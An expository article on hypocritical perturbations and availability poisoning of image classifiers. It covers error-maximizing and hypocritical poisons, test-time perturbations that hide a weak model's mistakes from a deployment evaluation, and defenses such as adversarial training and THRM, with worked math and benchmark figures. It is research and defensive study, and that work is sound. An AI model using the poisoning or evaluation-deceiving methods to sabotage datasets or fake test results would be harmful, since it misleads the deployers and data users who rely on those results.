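# Hypocritical perturbations as training-data poison

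## Poisoning a training set without changing its labels

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A standard target is the image classifier, a neural network that receives thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "cat" or "truck", and adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels. Some poisoners want the trained model to fail on one chosen picture or react to a hidden trigger. Others use availability poisoning, which aims to make a model trained on the altered data perform badly overall. They can do this without changing any labels, by altering each picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some papers call this a "delusive attack".

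A hypocritical perturbation is one such change. The poisoner takes a trained model, holds it fixed, and alters the image slightly so that the model becomes more confident in the correct label. This lowers the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) introduced the perturbation as a way to make a flawed model pass its tests, but using it in a training set can also damage models that other people later train on that set. A poisoner can instead push each image toward a wrong answer, and the two kinds of poison have quite different effects depending on how the victim trains the model.

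### Who poisons, and what they may change

The poisoner may be a saboteur. Companies collect training data from websites and users they know nothing about, and an enemy could plant altered images there. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites the accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competing products. Kaspersky denied it, and the paper treats the story as a false rumor, so it illustrates the concern but is not evidence of an actual attack.

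More often, the poisoner in these papers is the data's owner. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe an organization that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. For Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, the owner is a social media company whose competitors could scrape its users' photographs. For Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, it is the person who posts a selfie. Later papers have the same motive. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that perturbs every frame of a driving dataset before publishing it; a registered laboratory receives a secret key and, after a verification step, can remove the noise. *Train in Vain* (2026) applies the idea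 to collections of program code. In all of these papers, the poison works as a sort of copy protection, and the "victim" is whoever trains on the data without permission.

Studies of this kind of poisoning use much the same setup. The poisoner adds a small perturbation to the images in a clean training set and leaves the labels unchanged. The victim then trains a new model from scratch on the poisoned set. The poisoner wants to make the model's natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, as low as possible. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the poisoner does not know the victim's network architecture, starting parameters or training routine. Huang and colleagues stress that the poisoner also cannot change the images after releasing them.

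Correct labels make the poison hard to clean up. Tao and colleagues point out that the perturbations would survive even if an expert relabeled every image by hand. Filtering out poisoned images would not help either if the poisoner had perturbed all of them, since nothing would remain to train on.

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 low-resolution training images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, on which random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The attack budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the poisoner may add to an image, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single color value. The usual budget under it is 8/255, which means that no value on the 0-to-255 scale may change by more than 8, or about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found changes of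 this size invisible to people, and Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) still used the same budget in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and Tao and colleagues set the budget under it at 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a perturbation that changes every one of them by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, roughly 3.5 times that budget, and accuracies measured under one norm are therefore a poor guide to accuracies under the other.

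A more questionable assumption is that the poisoner perturbs the entire training set. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, defend it as realistic for an owner who releases a dataset, and as useful for studying the worst case. The effect of poisoning can depend heavily on this assumption. When Huang and colleagues poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with their own noise, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) reached a natural accuracy of 19.93%. When they left a fifth of the images clean, accuracy rose to 86.85%. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 84.30%, so adding the poisoned images did no harm and helped only slightly. Fowl and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different poison. With a tenth of the data clean, the victim model reached 85.34%, against 82.30% from that tenth alone.

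So these poisons can make images useless for training, but they do not spoil the clean images in the same dataset. That suits an owner who publishes a complete dataset and can poison all of it. On this evidence, a saboteur who can reach only part of what a company scrapes would achieve very little. *Train in Vain* does report an effect with only 10% of a code dataset poisoned, but it measures success differently. It counts the protection as effective if further training on the data fails to improve an already competent model.

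### The problem a poisoner would like to solve

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label, $p_i$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The poisoner's true aim is then

$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_P(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f_P\in\arg\min_f\sum_i L(f(x_i+p_i),\,y_i).$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's training, where $f_P$ is the model that best fits the perturbed images. The left-hand part describes the poisoner's choice of perturbations to maximize that model's expected loss on clean images. This is a two-level (bilevel) optimization because evaluating the outer objective requires solving the inner problem first. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), still gives this as the general form of indiscriminate poisoning.

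For simple models such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution, which early poisoning work used. For deep networks it does not, so the poisoner has to trace the perturbations' influence on the clean-image loss back through every parameter update of a complete training run to learn in which direction to shift them. Each shift changes the perturbations, so the next step of improvement requires another training run.

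*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, credits Muñoz-González and colleagues with a 2017 approximation, the "back-gradient" method, that drastically reduced the computation needed. According to Fowl and colleagues, however, its inventors found it ineffective against deep networks. In their earlier paper, Fowl and colleagues tried a more indirect approach, choosing perturbations so that each training step on the perturbed images would move the model, as nearly as possible, in a direction that worsens its performance on clean images.

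DeepConfuse, from Feng and colleagues, was the first method to make this kind of poisoning work on deep networks. They trained a second network, a noise generator, which takes an image and returns a perturbation within the budget. Alternating updates between the classifier and the generator did not converge, so they separated the two. In each trial, they first trained a classifier from random parameters on images with the generator's current noise, and recorded every step. Then, for each recorded step, they computed how one more update on noisy images would change the classifier, measured the updated classifier's loss on clean images, and adjusted the generator to increase that loss. They ran 500 trials.

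With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.032, slightly more than 8/255, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. (The clean figure is low because the classifier was small.) When given only the noise for a test image, the victim still predicted the right class 72.98% of the time, which indicates that it had learned to classify the noise.

In 2021, Tao and colleagues ran DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. It took 7,411.9 minutes, a little over five days, nearly all of it spent training the generator. This was more than 190 times as long as computing noise against one fixed model, which took 38.5 minutes in the same comparison (25.9 to train the model and 12.6 to perturb the images).

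### Three shortcuts

The methods that need less computation use only the loss of a model the poisoner already has, called the crafting model. They change each image to raise or lower that loss, without trying to predict what a future victim model will learn. In every row of the table, the perturbation must stay within the attack budget.

| Poison | What the poisoner solves | The crafting model |
|---|---|---|
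| Error-maximizing poison | $\max_{p_i} L(f_{\text{craft}}(x_i+p_i),\,y_i)$ | trained first, then fixed |
| Hypocritical perturbation | $\min_{p_i} L(f_{\text{craft}}(x_i+p_i),\,y_i)$ | trained first, then fixed |
| Bilevel error-minimizing noise | $\min_f \sum_i \min_{p_i} L(f(x_i+p_i),\,y_i)$ | trained together with the noise |

The first row is the standard method for making an adversarial example, an image altered to make a trained model err. Fowl and colleagues put such images into the training set under their original labels. They also used a variant that pushes the model toward a chosen wrong class, such as "cat" for every dog, by minimizing the loss on that class instead of maximizing the loss on the true one. Both versions are error-maximizing poisons.

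The formula for a hypocritical perturbation is the first formula with "min" in place of "max". The crafting model and the amount of computation can stay the same, and Tao and colleagues give a single timing for both kinds of perturbation.

Huang and colleagues also lower the loss, but they keep training the model as they do so. They train it for a limited number of steps on the images with their current noise, then update the noise across the data to lower the loss again, and repeat this until the model's error falls below a threshold. They reasoned that training has nothing to correct on an image whose loss is already near zero. The problem has two levels, like the poisoner's true problem, but here both levels lower the loss, and no step requires tracing influence through a finished training run. The method is close enough to the fixed-model version that Tao and colleagues (2022) treat it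 as another way to prepare a crafting model for the formula in the second row. But the fixed-model version is much weaker against a victim who trains in the ordinary way.

The shortcuts also differ in the data the poisoner needs. A fixed crafting model must be trained on clean data, which Fowl and colleagues concede is easier for a social media company than for poisoners in general. Once trained, the model can be used to poison images one at a time as they arrive. Fowl and colleagues object that joint training needs the whole dataset at once.

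### Two ways to train, and the features each one uses

Ordinary training is the inner problem from above: minimize the loss on the training images as given. Papers call it "natural" or "standard" training. It produces models that classify clean images well and that a tiny, well-chosen perturbation at test time can fool almost at will. Adversarial training is the usual remedy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as

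$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_d} L(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i).$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training first searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, then updates the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. The search normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that raise the loss and returns $\delta$ to the allowed range after each one. This form of training is therefore called PGD-AT. The limit on the size of $\delta$, written $\epsilon_d$, is the defense budget. A poisoner may also train the crafting model adversarially, and the limit used in that training is the crafting budget.

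Adversarial training and training on an error-maximizing poison both use adversarial examples, but Fowl and colleagues explain that the poison's perturbations are fixed. A model trained on the poison only has to fit one version of each image, whereas adversarial training computes new perturbations throughout and so pushes the model to classify correctly everywhere within the defense budget.

The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly after an attacker perturbs them up to a fixed limit. The best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks. Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy even without poisoning. On clean CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues measured 94.62% for a ResNet-18 after ordinary training and 85.18% after PGD-AT.

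One influential explanation for that trade-off comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has done the worst that the allowed perturbations permit:

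$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because its loss depends only on how well they predict the label. Adversarial training discourages reliance on the non-robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues found experimentally that such features exist in real images and carry a lot of information. They assigned each training image a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinarily trained model classified it as that class, and relabeled it with the target class. To a person, the entire resulting dataset looks mislabeled. A new model trained on it still did well on the original, unaltered test images, which it could only have learned to do from the small perturbations.

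The account does not cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues noted in 2019. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of model parameters. These bugs probably matter less for poisoning, because a poisoner who does not know the victim's network needs patterns that any network would pick up, such as non-robust features. An error-maximizing poison makes these features indicate a wrong label, while a hypocritical perturbation makes them indicate the true label more strongly than they do in any natural image.

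## December 2020: the perturbation and its first use, hiding a weak model's mistakes

A poisoner finds a hypocritical perturbation with projected gradient descent, the search that adversarial training already uses, run in the opposite direction. One backward pass through the trained network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is one number for each color value, positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. The search moves every color value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls the result back inside the limits, computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. With $p$ for the perturbation so far, each round is

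$$p\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\Big(p-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+p),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps each color value within $\epsilon$ of where it started, and between 0 and 255 so that the result is still a valid image. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* used an $\epsilon$ of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 2 on that scale, with 20 steps per image in its evaluations. With these settings, a color value of 100 whose gradient stays positive falls to 98, 96, 94 and 92 in four steps and then stops, while a value that starts at 3 can fall only to 0. Twenty steps of 2 add up to five times $\epsilon$, which leaves enough steps for a value to move back if its gradient changes sign along the way.

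Changing the minus sign in the formula to a plus gives an ordinary adversarial example. Keeping the minus sign but replacing the true label $y$ with a wrong label gives a targeted one. A hypocritical perturbation is therefore a targeted attack whose target is the correct label.

### A linear model by hand

The best perturbation for a linear model has an exact formula. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the model computes $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts the class with the matching sign. Its margin on an example is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls as the margin grows, so lowering the loss means raising the margin.

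Adding $p$ to the input changes the margin by $\sum_j y\,w_j\,p_j$. Each term involves a single feature, and the poisoner can maximize each one separately by moving that feature the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of $y\,w_j$:

$$p^*=y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad m(x+p^*)=m(x)+\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|.$$

Let $w=(2,\,-1,\,0.5)$, $b=0$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and take an example with label $+1$ and features $(0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.4)$. The model's output is $0.4-0.7+0.2=-0.1$, so it predicts the wrong class. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3.5, so the perturbation $(+0.1,\,-0.1,\,+0.1)$ adds $0.1\times3.5=0.35$ to the margin.

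| Input | Features | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) | −0.10 | 0.744 | wrong |
| Hypocritical | (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.576 | right |
| Adversarial | (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) | −0.45 | 0.943 | wrong |

No perturbation of this size could make the model correctly classify an example whose margin was below −0.35. But the gain grows with the number of features, so a change to an image that is too small to see can have a large effect on the output. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. If their weights had an average size of 0.05, a budget of 8/255 would add about 4.8 to the margin, or less if some color values were already at the end of their range.

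A single step of size $\epsilon$ reaches the optimum here because the signs of the gradient are the same at every input. In a deep network, the signs change with the image, so the poisoner has to keep recomputing the gradient and has no guarantee of finding the best perturbation within the budget.

### Flattering a bad model

Lue Tao and Songcan Chen described these perturbations in a preprint in December 2020. Lei Feng and Jinfeng Yi joined them for the version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. The paper is about the test a model must pass before it is deployed. An attacker alters the test images so that a substandard model gets them right. The deployer trusts the score and puts the model into use, where it fails on ordinary images.

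They call this attacker a "false friend". Its perturbations do help the model classify the altered images correctly, but they also make the model look more competent than it is, hence the word "hypocritical". A hypocritical example was originally defined as an input $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of an image $x$ that the model misclassifies, such that the model assigns $x'$ the correct label. The term was later used more broadly for training-set poisoning, where the attacker applies the same kind of perturbation to every image, including those that the crafting model already classifies correctly.

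*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* gives two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a developer collects test images from the internet, where malicious users may have altered them, and has people label them accurately. In the other, an attacker posing as a road cleaner alters a stop sign on a route where autonomous vehicles take their licensing test. Both attacks are harder to carry out than they sound, because the experiments computed the perturbations separately for each model after training, with full access to its parameters. Someone who uploads an image before the model exists lacks that access and would need perturbations that transfer from another model. The paper leaves the question of transfer to future work.

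The main experiment on CIFAR-10 used five ResNet-18 networks and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Four of the networks were trained on very different datasets, and the fifth was untrained.

| What the network trained on | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on hypocritically perturbed test images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random parameters) | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Random pixels in place of the images | 8.6% | 99.8% |
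| Real images with random labels | 9.8% | 100.0% |
| An error-maximizing poison | 11.1% | 100.0% |
| Clean data | 94.4% | 100.0% |

If the deployer required 99.9%, none of these networks would pass on clean images, but three would pass on the perturbed ones. On perturbed images, the score doesn't distinguish a good classifier from one that does no better than guessing.

The pattern held for other architectures and datasets, with exceptions mostly among models not trained on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tao and his co-authors also tested a small fully connected network, VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10, and every version trained on real images exceeded 99% accuracy on the perturbed test set. The perturbation raised the untrained fully connected network's accuracy from 8.56% to 99.56%, but the untrained WideResNet reached only 40.64%. They suggest this is because the deeper networks' starting weights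 are poorly scaled. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), an untrained ResNet-18 stayed below 8%, while one trained on random labels rose from under 1% to more than 99.8%.

The fourth row of the table bears directly on data poisoning. Critics of availability poisoning had objected that the victim would notice it, because a ruined model scores badly on a held-out test. The paper replies that this objection fails if the attacker can also perturb the test images. That is true, but the attacker must have access to both datasets and must obtain the trained model before perturbing the test images. Hiding the damage is also useful only to a saboteur, since an owner who poisons data to protect it has no reason to hide the effect.

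### Hypocritical risk

Hypocritical risk is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly after the most helpful perturbation within the budget:

$$R_{\text{hyp}}(f,\mathcal D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb 1\big(f(x')=y\big)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over a whole test set $\mathcal D$ this is an awkward number, since images that the model already gets right count toward it and an excellent model scores close to 1. The more useful version covers only the misclassified images, $\mathcal D^-$, and gives the share of mistakes that an attacker could hide. If $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate, the two are related by

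$$R_{\text{hyp}}(f,\mathcal D)=1-\big(1-R_{\text{hyp}}(f,\mathcal D^-)\big)\,R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D).$$

For example, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on clean CIFAR-10 classified 84.08% of the test images correctly, and 96.92% after hypocritical perturbation. The attacker could therefore hide about 81% of the model's mistakes, lowering its error rate from 15.92% to 3.08%.

PGD-AT was the first countermeasure in the paper, and there is a reason to expect only partial success from it. Its objective counts an image as a failure if any allowed perturbation makes the model wrong. A misclassified image is a failure from the start, whether or not a perturbation could correct it, so the objective gives no credit for a mistake that stays put. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, comes closer to what the defender needs. It adds a penalty for any change in the model's output when the image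 moves within the budget. The paper's own method, THRM, applies the penalty only to the hypocritical direction:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{hyp}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_{\text{hyp}}$ is the hypocritically perturbed image, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A model that does well on this objective keeps making its mistakes even when someone perturbs the images to hide them.

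Raising $\lambda$ lets fewer mistakes be hidden but also produces more of them, so a fair comparison needs settings with similar accuracy on clean images. These pairs come close:

| Dataset | Method | $\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Mistakes an attacker could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 5 | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | THRM | 40 | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 1 | 64.1% | 80.0% |
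| CIFAR-100 | THRM | 100 | 62.7% | 30.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 5 | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | THRM | 100 | 48.3% | 23.9% |

THRM does better on all three datasets, and its advantage is much larger when there are many classes, but it protects less well against ordinary adversarial examples. In the CIFAR-10 pair, robust accuracy was 40.8% for THRM and 53.3% for TRADES, so *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* recommends TRADES to anyone concerned about both attacks. Even with the strongest penalty tested on CIFAR-10, $\lambda=100$, 46.3% of THRM's mistakes and 39.4% of TRADES's could still be hidden, at natural accuracies of 73.7% and 65.8% respectively.

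These percentages can make a defense look better than it is, because they are shares of each network's mistakes, and the defended networks make more mistakes. The ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 5.6%, and the attacker could hide all of its mistakes, so the perturbed test overstated its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The overstatement was 12.8 points for the PGD-AT network and 12.2 for THRM at $\lambda=100$. On clean training data, the defenses therefore reduced the share of mistakes that an attacker could hide but widened the gap between reported and true accuracy. A deployer who relies on the score would probably care more about the gap.

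The paper gives a toy example of why low hypocritical risk is not enough. A classifier that always answers "positive" has zero hypocritical risk on its mistakes, since no perturbation can change its answer. In the example, it errs three times as often as the best possible classifier, though an attacker could hide all of the best classifier's mistakes.

These measurements all depend on a particular search, and a better one might hide more mistakes. To get a guaranteed upper limit, Tao and his co-authors used an $\ell_\infty$-dist net, in which changing every input value by at most $\epsilon$ changes each class score by at most $\epsilon$. If a wrong class leads the true class by more than $2\epsilon$, no allowed perturbation can close the gap, because the wrong class's score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and the true class's can rise by at most $\epsilon$. Trained on clean CIFAR-10 data,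 this network had a natural accuracy of 56.66%. The search hid 47.07% of its mistakes, and the bound shows that no attack could hide more than 62.76%. The paper's text describes nearly half of the errors as safe from any attack, but the bound guarantees this for only about 37%.

Another result suggests that a model's mistakes are easy to hide this way. On images that the adversarially trained models got wrong, pushing the model to the correct class succeeded far more often than pushing it to any particular class picked in advance, probably because the correct class was often already the model's second choice.

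### From test images to training images

At test time, the attacker perturbs images using the same model that is being tested. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so its accuracy on clean images stays poor, and the harm comes from the decision to deploy it.

When the same images become training data, the model that guided the perturbations is only the crafting model. The victim is a new network that never sees the clean version of any training image but later has to classify clean images. The poisoner no longer needs access to the model under attack, which does not exist yet.

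Lowering the crafting model's loss does not guarantee harm to the victim. In the linear example above, every training image labeled $+1$ receives the same shift, $(+0.1,\,-0.1,\,+0.1)$, and every image labeled $-1$ receives its negative. A new model could fit the training set by detecting this shift, which clean test images do not contain. But the shift is derived from the crafting model's weights, so if that model classifies clean images well, a victim that learns the shift may also learn something that helps it classify them. Tao and colleagues tried the perturbation as a training poison in February 2021.

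## February 2021: the same perturbation as a training poison

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) turned hypocritical perturbations into a training poison in *Provable Defense Against Delusive Poisoning*. They argued that adversarial training protects a victim when the labels are correct and the perturbations are small. They needed attacks to test this, but DeepConfuse took five days to run, so they wrote five much faster ones, which they describe as by-products of the work. They submitted the first version on 9 February 2021 and the last in December, under the title *Better Safe Than Sorry*.

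Two of the paper's five attacks, P1 and P2, can be compared directly. P1 is an error-maximizing poison, and P2 consists of hypocritical perturbations. Both compute a separate perturbation for each image, whereas the other three attacks give all images in a class the same one.

### Two poisons from one classifier

For both poisons, the crafting model was a classifier the experimenters had trained in the ordinary way. They used the version of the error-maximizing poison that pushes each image toward a chosen wrong class, so they also needed a rule assigning every class a different target, such as "car" for airplanes and "bird" for cars.

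Ilyas and colleagues had built a similar dataset, but they changed each label to match the perturbation. Here the label matches the picture and contradicts the perturbation. Every airplane in the training set carries the non-robust features of a car, so a victim model can learn that those features mean "airplane". A clean car has the same features naturally, so the model later counts them as evidence for the wrong class. The fixed rule matters because it pairs each set of features with the same wrong label throughout the dataset.

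A hypocritical perturbation instead gives an airplane image more of the features the classifier already uses to recognize airplanes. It is less obvious why this would harm a model trained on the perturbed images. Tao and colleagues reasoned that the added features would appear in every training image but would be relatively sparse in clean ones, so a model that relied on them too much would do badly on the clean test set. They cite the earlier work on hypocritical examples and research on "unadversarial examples", which are objects designed to be easy for a vision system to recognize.

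The main CIFAR-10 experiment used an attack budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The search took 100 gradient steps of size $\epsilon/5$ per image, compared with 20 steps in the test-time paper. The victim model was a ResNet-18 trained for 150 epochs on the poisoned training set. The table gives its results on the 10,000 unaltered test images after ordinary training.

| Training set | Natural accuracy | Error rate |
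|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 5.38% |
| Hypocritical perturbations (P2) | 61.35% | 38.65% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 84.24% |
| Error-maximizing poison (P1) | 15.70% | 84.30% |

The error-maximizing poison did as much damage as DeepConfuse. Hypocritical perturbations did less than half as much, lowering accuracy by 33 points instead of 79. They still made the training images much less useful. The victim model, trained on 50,000 perturbed images, was less accurate than the model Fowl and colleagues trained on 5,000 clean ones (82.30%), though the training setups differed somewhat. But the victim still classified three images in five correctly, which would hardly satisfy an owner who wants to make a dataset useless to others.

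Each figure comes from a single run. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on 61.35% is only about half a percentage point, but this excludes variation between training runs, which the experiment did not measure. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 46-point gap between the two poisons. The 61.35% figure is less certain, and it probably does not represent the most damage a poisoner could do with this kind of perturbation, because the attacks were by-products. The paper does not specify the crafting model's architecture for this experiment. If it was another ResNet-18, the poisoner had the advantage of matching the victim's architecture.

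The error-maximizing poison can lower accuracy further than it did here. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that such a poison can reduce natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues call both kinds of perturbation effective against ordinary training. Both do lower accuracy substantially, but by very different amounts.

### Other networks and the cost

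Tao and colleagues tested whether the perturbations also work on networks other than the one used to craft them. They crafted the perturbations with a VGG-16, an older and simpler design than a ResNet, under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, then trained VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the same poisoned data. They report that the poisons transferred well to all four networks, except for one of the class-wide attacks on DenseNet-121. When VGG-16 was both the crafting model and the victim, the error-maximizing poison was again the more damaging of the two. The paper gives these results only as charts, which are better evidence for the ranking than for the exact size of any effect.

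The attacks also worked on a task without human labels. In rotation-based self-supervised learning, a network learns to tell whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the features it learns are then used for ordinary classification. The poisoner can treat the angle as the label and perturb the images accordingly. Tao and colleagues found that this disrupted the rotation task and left the network with poor features for classification, even when the final classifier was trained on clean data.

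Mixing more clean images into the poisoned training set raised natural accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. This fits the earlier evidence that these poisons do little to stop a model from learning from clean images in the same dataset.

Either poison took 38.5 minutes to produce on consumer graphics cards, and most of that time went into training the classifier. Someone who already has a trained classifier only needs to generate the perturbations, which takes about 15 milliseconds per image. Hypocritical perturbations are therefore much faster to produce than DeepConfuse but no faster than the error-maximizing poison. A poisoner would have no reason to prefer them to the error-maximizing poison against a victim who trains in the ordinary way.

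### One strong feature and many weak ones

To study the difference between the two poisons, Tao and colleagues analyzed an artificial problem that has an exact solution. There are two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, all with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\,\sigma^2),\qquad x_j\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,\sigma^2)\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,d.$$

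The strong feature averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, while each weak feature averages $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, a classifier that used a single weak feature would be right 50.4% of the time. Together, 10,000 weak features are exactly as informative as the strong feature, and a classifier that used either the weak features or the strong one alone would be right 84.1% of the time.

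The poisoner can move every feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta$. This is enough to reverse a weak feature but too little to change the strong one much, and both poisons leave the strong feature unchanged. The error-maximizing poison shifts each weak feature by $2\eta$ away from the correct class, changing its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The hypocritical perturbation shifts it by the same amount toward the correct class, changing its mean to $3\eta y$. In this model $\eta<1/3$, so even a tripled weak feature remains weaker than the strong one.

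The victim has unlimited poisoned data and learns the best possible classifier for it. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this classifier is linear, and its weights are the average values of the features in class $+1$:

$$w_{\text{clean}}=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta),\qquad w_{\text{P2}}=(1,3\eta,\dots,3\eta),\qquad w_{\text{P1}}=(1,-\eta,\dots,-\eta).$$

Now let the victim classify clean examples, whose features have means $\mu y$ with $\mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$. Its margin, $y(w\cdot x)$, is a sum of normal variables and so is normal itself, with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, natural accuracy (the chance of a positive margin) is therefore

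$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

Write $s=d\eta^2$ for the combined strength of the weak features, on a scale where the strong feature counts as 1. Putting in the three sets of weights gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:}&\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+s}}{\sigma}\right)\\[4pt]
\text{hypocritical (P2):}&\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9s}}\right)\\[4pt]
\text{error-maximizing (P1):}&\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\sigma\sqrt{1+s}}\right)
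\end{aligned}$$

By the paper's Theorem 2, both poisons lower natural accuracy for any $\eta>0$, and the error-maximizing one lowers it more. Squaring the fractions shows that the clean classifier is more accurate than the hypocritical victim, because $(1+s)(1+9s)$ exceeds $(1+3s)^2$ by $4s$. The hypocritical victim is in turn more accurate than the error-maximizing one. If $s\ge1$, this is because the last fraction is zero or negative. If $s<1$, it is because $(1+3s)^2(1+s)$ exceeds $(1-s)^2(1+9s)$ by $32s^2$.

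### Reversing a feature and exaggerating it

With $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, the combined strength $s$ is 1. The next table splits each victim's average margin on clean examples into the part from the strong feature and the part from all the weak ones.

| Victim trained on | From the strong feature | From the weak features | Average margin | Standard deviation | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
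| Clean data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 92.1% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.16 | 89.7% |
| Error-maximizing poison | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 50.0% |

A model trained on hypocritical perturbations gives the weak features three times the weight they should have. Every weight still has the right sign, so the weak features still push the margin in the correct direction. The average margin doubles, but its standard deviation grows by a factor of 2.24, so a few more examples are misclassified. The model is still more accurate than a classifier that ignores the weak features, which would score 84.1%.

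Training on the error-maximizing poison gives the weak features weights of the right size but the wrong sign. On clean data, these features count against the correct answer, and with these numbers they exactly cancel the strong feature, so the victim model does no better than chance.

The number of weak features changes the two kinds of damage in different ways. With $\sigma$ and $\eta$ as before, the formulas give:

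| Weak features, $d$ | Clean | Hypocritical | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| 3,333 | 87.6% | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| 40,000 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 9.0% |

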